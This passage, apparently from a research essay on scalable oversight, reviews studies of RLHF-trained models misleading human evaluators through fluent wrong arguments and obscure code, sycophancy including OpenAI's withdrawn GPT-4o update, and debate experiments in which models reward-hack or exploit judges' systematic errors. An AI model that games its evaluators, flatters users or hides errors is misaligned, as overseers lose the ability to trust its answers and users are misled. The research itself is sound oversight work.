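| Wrong answers made fluent | 60% | 82% | 66% |
| More often right, wrong answers plain | 70% | 75% | 84% |

Making the model's errors fluent raises approval by 12 points without making its answers more accurate, while a ten-point gain in accuracy raises approval by only 5. With plain wording, the model would have to be right 84% of the time to reach 82% approval. Fluent errors also reduce the reward for being correct, because replacing a plain error with a right answer raises the chance of approval by 50 points, but replacing a fluent error raises it by only 20.

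Someone may have learned that approved answers are right 77% of the time. If she still trusts them that much after the errors become fluent, she has a credibility excess of about 11 percentage points, because approval has become weaker evidence even though her own judgement has not changed.

The example doesn't show that a model will gain approval through fluency rather than accuracy. That depends partly on what the model can learn, since a model with no way to find the right answer can only improve its wording.

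### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks, using small models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

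The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. A task-specific one predicted how people had judged earlier arguments about such passages. A general one predicted users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of the programs to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically run two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

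| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%. The changes in approval, error and correctness in that setting imply that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 9.3 points as a share of all answers, and approvals of right ones by about 0.1, so almost all the extra approval went to errors. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

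The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). After RLHF, they also marked more wrong arguments as certainly right. But the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "not sure", so their stated confidence was not a true probability. The study is therefore better evidence of what they accepted than of how strongly they believed it.

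Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contained signs that they were wrong. One began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Readers therefore lost the kind of clue that most often led people to reject GPT-3.5's wrong explanations in the study by Si and colleagues.

Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find. Training on approval can favour anything that hides errors, including hard-to-read code as well as fluent wording.

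Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

### Faults in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training may have produced much of the effect. When they reran the version with passages and the general reward model, their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

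They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that about 86 to 88% of examples did not. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it was never given the story. This meant training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. Guessing between two options would also give a score of about 50%.

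Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for much of the improvement. But even with the cut stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the setup.

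The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became hard to read.

The original team told Chandna and colleagues that it left out information by design, because real raters often cannot check a long document and judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story either. The team also replied publicly that truncation remains common among companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories, and it stood by its description of the deception as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices and that the earlier judges had other sources of information.

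The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Raters who can't check a document are a problem, and a reward model fitted to their choices would miss the same errors they do. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, and a developer has little reason to hide most of a document from the language model answering questions about it.

The critique also has limits, because Chandna and colleagues repaired and tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Higher accuracy also doesn't show how the model's credibility changed. A model that is right 72% of the time may still have become more persuasive when it is wrong, and only a new test with people could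 show whether it had.

The human results still show that people can become much worse at judging a model when its training rewards persuasion and gives it little chance to be right, but they are weak evidence about better-run training. The critique affects the programming result least, but that result comes from ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

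*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support from a different experiment. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These results don't show whether the responses led anyone to believe something false.

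### How a taste for agreement grows

Agreeing with people is another way to win their approval. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, such as by accepting a false premise or confirming a mistaken calculation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

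Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can enlarge such a preference. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer to a mistaken user earns one reward and every correcting answer earns another. Idealised RLHF then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the logarithm of 0.60/0.40, or about 0.41. If the model agreed with 20% of mistaken users before training and β is 5, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to about 1.9, which means the model now agrees with about 65% of them. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a large change in a model.

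Training on human approval can make agreement rarer even when raters usually favour it, because a few errors that they reliably catch can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average reward gap between the agreeing answer and the alternative is then slightly negative, so light training reduces agreement.

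Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreeing with users over correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The original responses came from a model instructed to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

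### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions, and three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

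Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because sycophancy makes users like the model.

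An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, objects that the company never promised to stop using such votes as a reward.

The votes came from users, and Chandna and colleagues stress that training on users' feedback differs from training on hired annotators' ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason users might be worse judges, which is that someone rating the answer to her own question may believe the mistake in her question, so a correction looks wrong to her. They predict more sycophancy when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, but they did not test this.

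### Newer measurements of sycophancy

Users also seem to trust sycophantic models more. Lee (2026), writing in Korean in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. Human advisers endorsed users' conduct 39% of the time, and Lee puts the average rate for the 11 models studied 49 percentage points higher. The figure appeared in English-language reports as "49% more often", which would be a much smaller gap, but Lee argues that the results for individual models fit only the larger one.

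The models also took the writer's side in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had blamed the writer. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked once with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again.

An adviser's support is evidence that someone behaved well only to the extent that the adviser would have disagreed if they had behaved badly. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that she behaved well in a quarrel. A frank friend supports 95% of people who behaved well and 20% of those who did not, so the friend's support should raise her confidence to about 88%. If a model also supports 95% of the first group but 51% of the second (the only figure here taken from the study), its support should raise her confidence only to about 74%. If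 she trusts the model as much as the friend, she gives it a credibility excess of about 14 points.

Measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for instance, treats validating a correct claim as helpful. When a model agrees with a false claim, it may also simply not know the right answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials on medical questions, therefore includes conversations in which the model answers before the user makes a false claim. If the model answers correctly and then adopts the false claim, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

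The wording of a test also affects its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that sycophancy rates change substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion. The paper warns that researchers often score responses with an AI judge that nobody has compared with human judgement. A single sycophancy rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

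Sycophancy has persisted as models have improved. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of weaknesses documented in earlier language models. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

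Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from raters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at different stages of training, using factual questions, matters of opinion, and social and moral dilemmas. If a model already agrees too readily before it is trained on raters' choices, those choices cannot be the whole cause, and better raters would remove only part of the problem. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues is compatible with that possibility, because in their formula training multiplies the model's existing tendency to agree.

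## Consultancy and debate experiments

Even a better rater hears only one side if the model that wrote an answer also explains it. In debate, a second model argues for a different answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for overseeing AI systems with more knowledge than the people judging them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a model facing an opponent would do best by telling the truth. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

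### How the protocols work

Researchers call the overseer in these experiments the judge. A typical consultancy session has four steps:

1. The researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and pick at random which of the two the adviser, called the consultant, must defend.
2. The judge reads the question and both answers, and often states how likely she thinks each one is.
3. The consultant argues for its answer and the judge questions it, usually for about three rounds.
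4. The judge chooses an answer and states her confidence.

In a debate, researchers assign two advisers different answers to defend. The advisers usually write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then reply to each other in later rounds. Some judges can ask questions, while others only read the transcript. Researchers often allow a consultant twice as many words per round as each debater, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats.

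Because the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's two kinds of error count equally:

accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2

In consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who accepts everything scores 50%. A more careful judge who accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones scores 75%. If the adviser were right on 90% of questions, the same judge would score 87%, less than the 90% she would get by accepting everything. Her score would then no longer show that she can tell right answers from wrong ones.

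Consultancy also makes credibility excess easier to measure. If a judge knows that the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, her confidence in that answer should average about 50% over many sessions. If it averages 70%, she has an average excess of about 20 points, however strong the individual arguments were. This is weaker evidence of excess if the judge doesn't know about the random assignment, since she may reasonably expect an AI to be right more than half the time.

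In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half its sessions because the researchers tell it to, not because training rewarded it for misleading people.

### The objection that consultancy is too easy to beat

Debate should be expected to outperform consultancy, because a debate judge always hears the case for the right answer and a consultancy judge hears it only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Consultancy also differs from ordinary advice, since ordinary advisers are right much more than half the time and are not told to defend answers they would not have given.

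One response is to let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, provided developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues' experiment was close to this design, since GPT-4 also chose its own answers.

In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, a judge can score well by deferring. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the adviser's chosen answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who accepted its answers without reading its arguments would therefore have scored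 over 90% while providing no oversight.

Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an adviser gains by telling the truth:

score difference = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

p(right) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an adviser has argued for it, and p(wrong) is the probability she gives to the wrong answer after an adviser has argued for that. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero however often the adviser is right.

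This measure lets researchers compare debate with consultancy without guessing how often a future AI would choose to lie. In a small trial with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did best, and consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone. Researchers who use the measure must assume that a model told to argue for a falsehood argues much as a real deceiver would, which nobody can yet confirm.

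### Debates about stories the judge could not read

The first encouraging results came from questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers had the whole text, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost useless, and most judges in Michael and colleagues' study started out giving each answer a probability close to 50%.

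In that experiment, the advisers were people, many of them from New York University's debating team. Judges chose when to stop, and each extra round lowered their score slightly. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, whereas in 52% of their errors in consultancy, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence from them. If more skilful debaters miss less and more skilful consultants hide more, debate should improve as advisers become better at arguing, and consultancy should get worse.

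Consistent with that prediction, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse when the advisers were people rather than GPT-4. When GPT-4 argued, accuracy did not differ between the two protocols. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving, but people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied persuasiveness more directly. GPT-4-Turbo wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The table gives judges' accuracy in both experiments.

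| Judges and advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Greater persuasiveness helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right answers, probably because the judge already believed most of the right answers. In debates, it helped the honest side more. The method for selecting arguments did not depend on knowing which answers were true, so the honest side's growing advantage must have come from having better material.

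The AI judge's 54% in consultancy is close to what it would score by always believing the arguing AI. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that believed the arguing AI about 90% of the time. At that rate, a judge can score at most 60% in consultancy, even if every answer it rejects is wrong.

Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by giving the judge quotations from a text the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding tasks in which the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was worse at the subject. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding, logic and pictures, with AI models from 2024 as both advisers and judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the text. On the other tasks,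 it made little or no difference.

They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Judges were just as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right answer. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges believed right answers a little less often and wrong ones much less often. Whether debate is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In a hypothetical case where an opponent cut acceptance from 90% to 85% for right answers and from 90% to 60% for wrong ones, debate would improve accuracy only if the adviser were wrong on more than one question in seven. But accepting a wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting a right one, in which case debate could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable adviser.

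### Judges who already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong feelings, instead of obscure science-fiction stories. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who judged claims true or false before and after sessions with GPT-4o, which had to cite sources. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

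Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views about the pandemic, who finished at 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Broadly correct beliefs about the pandemic therefore did not protect people from a consultant arguing for a specific falsehood.

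The paper reports separately on consultants who agreed with the judge at first and those who did not. Combining the two groups gives the share of judges who agreed with the consultant before and after hearing it.

| Consultant's position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The consultant's arguments raised judges' belief in its claims by about 22 points when it was right and about 23 when it was wrong, so they made judges no better at telling true claims from false ones. Judges still accepted more true claims than false ones afterwards, but only because they had done so before hearing the arguments.

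People's stated confidence was also much less accurate after consultancy, with a Brier score of 0.335 compared with 0.231 after debate. These figures seem to use the version of the score in which always answering 50% gets 0.25. If so, people who had just consulted GPT-4o would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a similar contrast in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), using a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants, divided among five versions of the experiment, judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built reliable supersonic aircraft.

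Each participant then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it had funded research into them and dropped the idea as unworkable. Participants gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. In the aircraft debate, the side defending the false statement had to maintain that reliable supersonic airliners did not exist, and its opponent pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976.

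| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |

The consultant made people 16 points more confident but no more accurate. If we read their ratings as probabilities, which is only roughly right, average confidence rose from 6 to 25 points above accuracy. In the debate group, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10, so people were still overconfident, but less so.

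The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% slightly overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group began ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and a nine-point difference between the final scores of two groups this small could easily be due to chance. Better evidence for debate is that 19 of the 23 people who switched answers after a debate switched to the right one, compared with 16 of the 34 who switched after consultancy.

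AI judges gained much less. Most models were already accurate when the researchers asked them the questions without suggesting any belief, so debate could add little. Accuracy rose significantly only for GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to hold a true or false view of the topic. Results again varied, and with Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to push judges further toward their assigned view. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also warn that a model instructed to hold a false view may be following instructions rather than weighing arguments, so these results are a poor guide to how AI judges handle their own beliefs.

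### Anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length

The debaters in these experiments mostly argued straightforwardly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, also October 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. Two models argued over who had committed the crime in a short detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and could not invent facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

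In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring rearranged the argument so that an early piece of information would dominate.
- Fallacies included straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon replaced ordinary words with technical or legalistic ones.
- Verbosity made the case longer and added one more supporting reason.

The researchers varied whether the side accusing the real culprit or its opponent used the technique, so they could separate the technique's effect from the effect of being right. Psychologists had already found that length and scientific-sounding detail make explanations more satisfying, but their participants did not usually hear anyone argue the other side.

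Together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, because far fewer people had read debates of each type. The data therefore support an effect of the techniques as a group but don't show which ones work. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret, since an extra reason may deserve some extra belief.

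Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the technique persuaded at least one judge and put off none, and had the others rewritten. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for techniques that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical piece of jargon might have a smaller effect. Training debaters against an AI judge would involve a similar search on a much larger scale, so the screening makes the result more relevant to training than to everyday use.

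The other, more important feature is that the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the technique, to change as little as possible between versions. The opponent was still answering the original argument, so it could never point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work through that kind of reply. The experiment shows that judges respond to rhetoric that goes unchallenged in a debate, which is a weaker conclusion than the title suggests.

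Some participants may have challenged the technique themselves. The 88 who could say which side had used it chose that side less often (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But they answered after giving their verdicts, so some may simply have found more fault with the side they had rejected.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

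These results are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues, because a protocol can make people more accurate on average and still leave them open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues tested whether people get closer to the truth after hearing both sides, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether style can change the verdict within a debate.

In Carro and colleagues' debates, the honest side won about 58% of the time and the dishonest side 42%. The tasks were very different, but if the effects simply added up, a technique worth 8.6 points would raise the dishonest side's win rate to about 51% when only that side used it, eliminating the advantage of telling the truth. If only the honest side used it, that side would win about 66% of the time. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel.

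The material also differed. Learning that Concorde carried paying passengers nearly settles the matter. Liu and colleagues used detective stories that allowed competing interpretations of the same evidence, and they had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty. Style probably has more influence when no single fact decides the question. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

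### Training on the verdicts

Debate was originally proposed as a training method in which a model earns a reward when the judge sides with it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made a judge more accurate. Whether the judge's accuracy would keep improving with more training depends on how good the verdicts are.

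Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined judges' verdicts without training any model on them. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then ruled on the solution. The critic was free to agree, so neither model had to defend a position it judged false. The researchers compared the results with open consultancy.

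The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false rejection rate hardly changed. False acceptances are worse than false rejections in training because they reward faulty work rather than just failing to reward good work.

In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. For example, when gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. According to Elasky and colleagues, such judges summarised the critic's objections as testimony when they should have verified them.

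Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. A more practical finding is that a single critique helped the judge about as much as a full debate with further rounds of rebuttal. The paper leaves open whether rebuttals would help more during training.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, worry that models rewarded for winning will learn to persuade. Instead of having two advisers with different answers compete, they had them look for the exact point on which they disagreed and change their answers if the other side was right. On very hard academic questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be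 as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest adviser.

The best evidence on training itself comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the judge instead of doing the task well. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They chose mathematics because they could check the final answers and see when the judge was being fooled.

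Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to fool the judge, and its real performance suffered. With a critic arguing against it, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy, recovering 45% of the performance gap. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, say they are most interested in tasks that no program can fully grade, such as writing code that is easy to maintain as well as passing its tests. The experiment did not include such tasks or human judges.

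Unless the researchers constrained both the solver and the critic, training also risked producing a critic that fooled the judge, rather than a solver that did so. *Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from training models on debate games. The proposed answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

A judge may also be unable to follow a long argument, so theorists have proposed recursive debates, in which the debaters break a problem into smaller parts until one is simple enough for the judge to decide. One weakness is that a dishonest debater may split a false argument into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows the argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem.

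Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, show that a dishonest debater could win if the judge at the end of this process makes systematic errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of simple claims. If her errors are random, a dishonest debater cannot predict them and will usually lose. But if she always misjudges the same kind of claim, such as claims about base rates, a debater that has learned this can try to steer every argument toward one, and her 95% average accuracy would offer little protection. Training makes this more likely because it rewards whichever arguments win.

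Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of varied judges as a possible protection. If three judges each err on 20% of claims, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on only 10.4%. If all three make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 20%. Carro and colleagues' results partly fit this. Enlarging panels of copies of one AI model from three members to seven did not make them significantly more accurate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these models also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

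The researchers put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The models that produced the debates had not been trained to exploit a jury, so the experiment does not test the danger that Voudouris and colleagues describe.

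## Reducing excess without creating deficit

Miranda Fricker's remedy for prejudiced hearers is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who has it notices that prejudice may be affecting how much she believes someone, and corrects for it. Ideally, she gives the speaker the credibility they would have had without the prejudice. If she can't tell how much to correct, she can make her judgement more tentative or suspend it. If she has to reach a verdict, she can look for more evidence.

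Fricker had credibility deficits in mind, so her hearer usually corrects by giving a speaker more credibility. Someone who believes a speaker too much has to give less, and Carmona (2022) points out in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* that going too far creates a deficit. The error is also hard to notice. In *There's No Justice* (2016), which argues that pursuing a virtue is not the solution, Sherman observes that people think most of their current judgements are accurate, since otherwise they would have changed them. Carmona adds that people who do correct themselves usually correct too little. An overseer of AI has an advantage over Fricker's hearer because she can sometimes compare her confidence with a record of how often the system was right.

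Carmona doubts that suspending judgement helps much, since a hearer who does so acts much like one who disbelieves. In oversight, likewise, a correct answer that nobody approves is no more useful than a rejected one. Carmona prefers to seek evidence by talking further with the speaker, but this is less useful with a chatbot. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned GPT-3.5 ended up slightly less accurate than if they had accepted its original answers. An overseer also needs something to check the chatbot's answers against, because more conversation only gives her more text from the same source.

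### Why a uniform discount is not enough

The simplest way to correct for an AI's fluency is to believe all of its output a little less, but this worsens any deficit toward clumsy answers. In the earlier example, an overseer was 98% confident in well-written answers and 82% confident in clumsy ones, when both kinds were right 90% of the time. If she subtracts eight points from everything, her confidence in the well-written answers becomes accurate, but her deficit on the clumsy ones doubles to 16 points.

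Even when the credibility excess is spread evenly, a discount doesn't help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, she reviews 100 answers and accepts any in which she is more than 80% confident.

| Confidence before discount | Confidence after discount | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 42 | 8 |
| 85% | 75% | 38 | 12 |

Before the discount, she accepts all 100 answers. Afterwards, her confidence is close to what the evidence supports, 84% for the first group and 76% for the other, and she accepts only the first group. Her false acceptance rate falls from 100% to 40%, but her false rejection rate rises from zero to 47.5%. She has rejected 38 right answers to stop 12 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false rejection. Her discrimination is unchanged because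 she still ranks the answers in the same order.

Remedies also take reviewers' time, and one that is worth the time with one model may not be with a more accurate one. Suppose a remedy adds 30 seconds to every review and lowers the false acceptance rate from 50% to 40%. If one answer in ten is wrong, the remedy stops one more error per hundred answers, which takes 50 minutes of extra review. If one in fifty is wrong, stopping each additional error takes more than four hours.

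### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a decision so that the person has to think about it. In medicine, they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of its competence.

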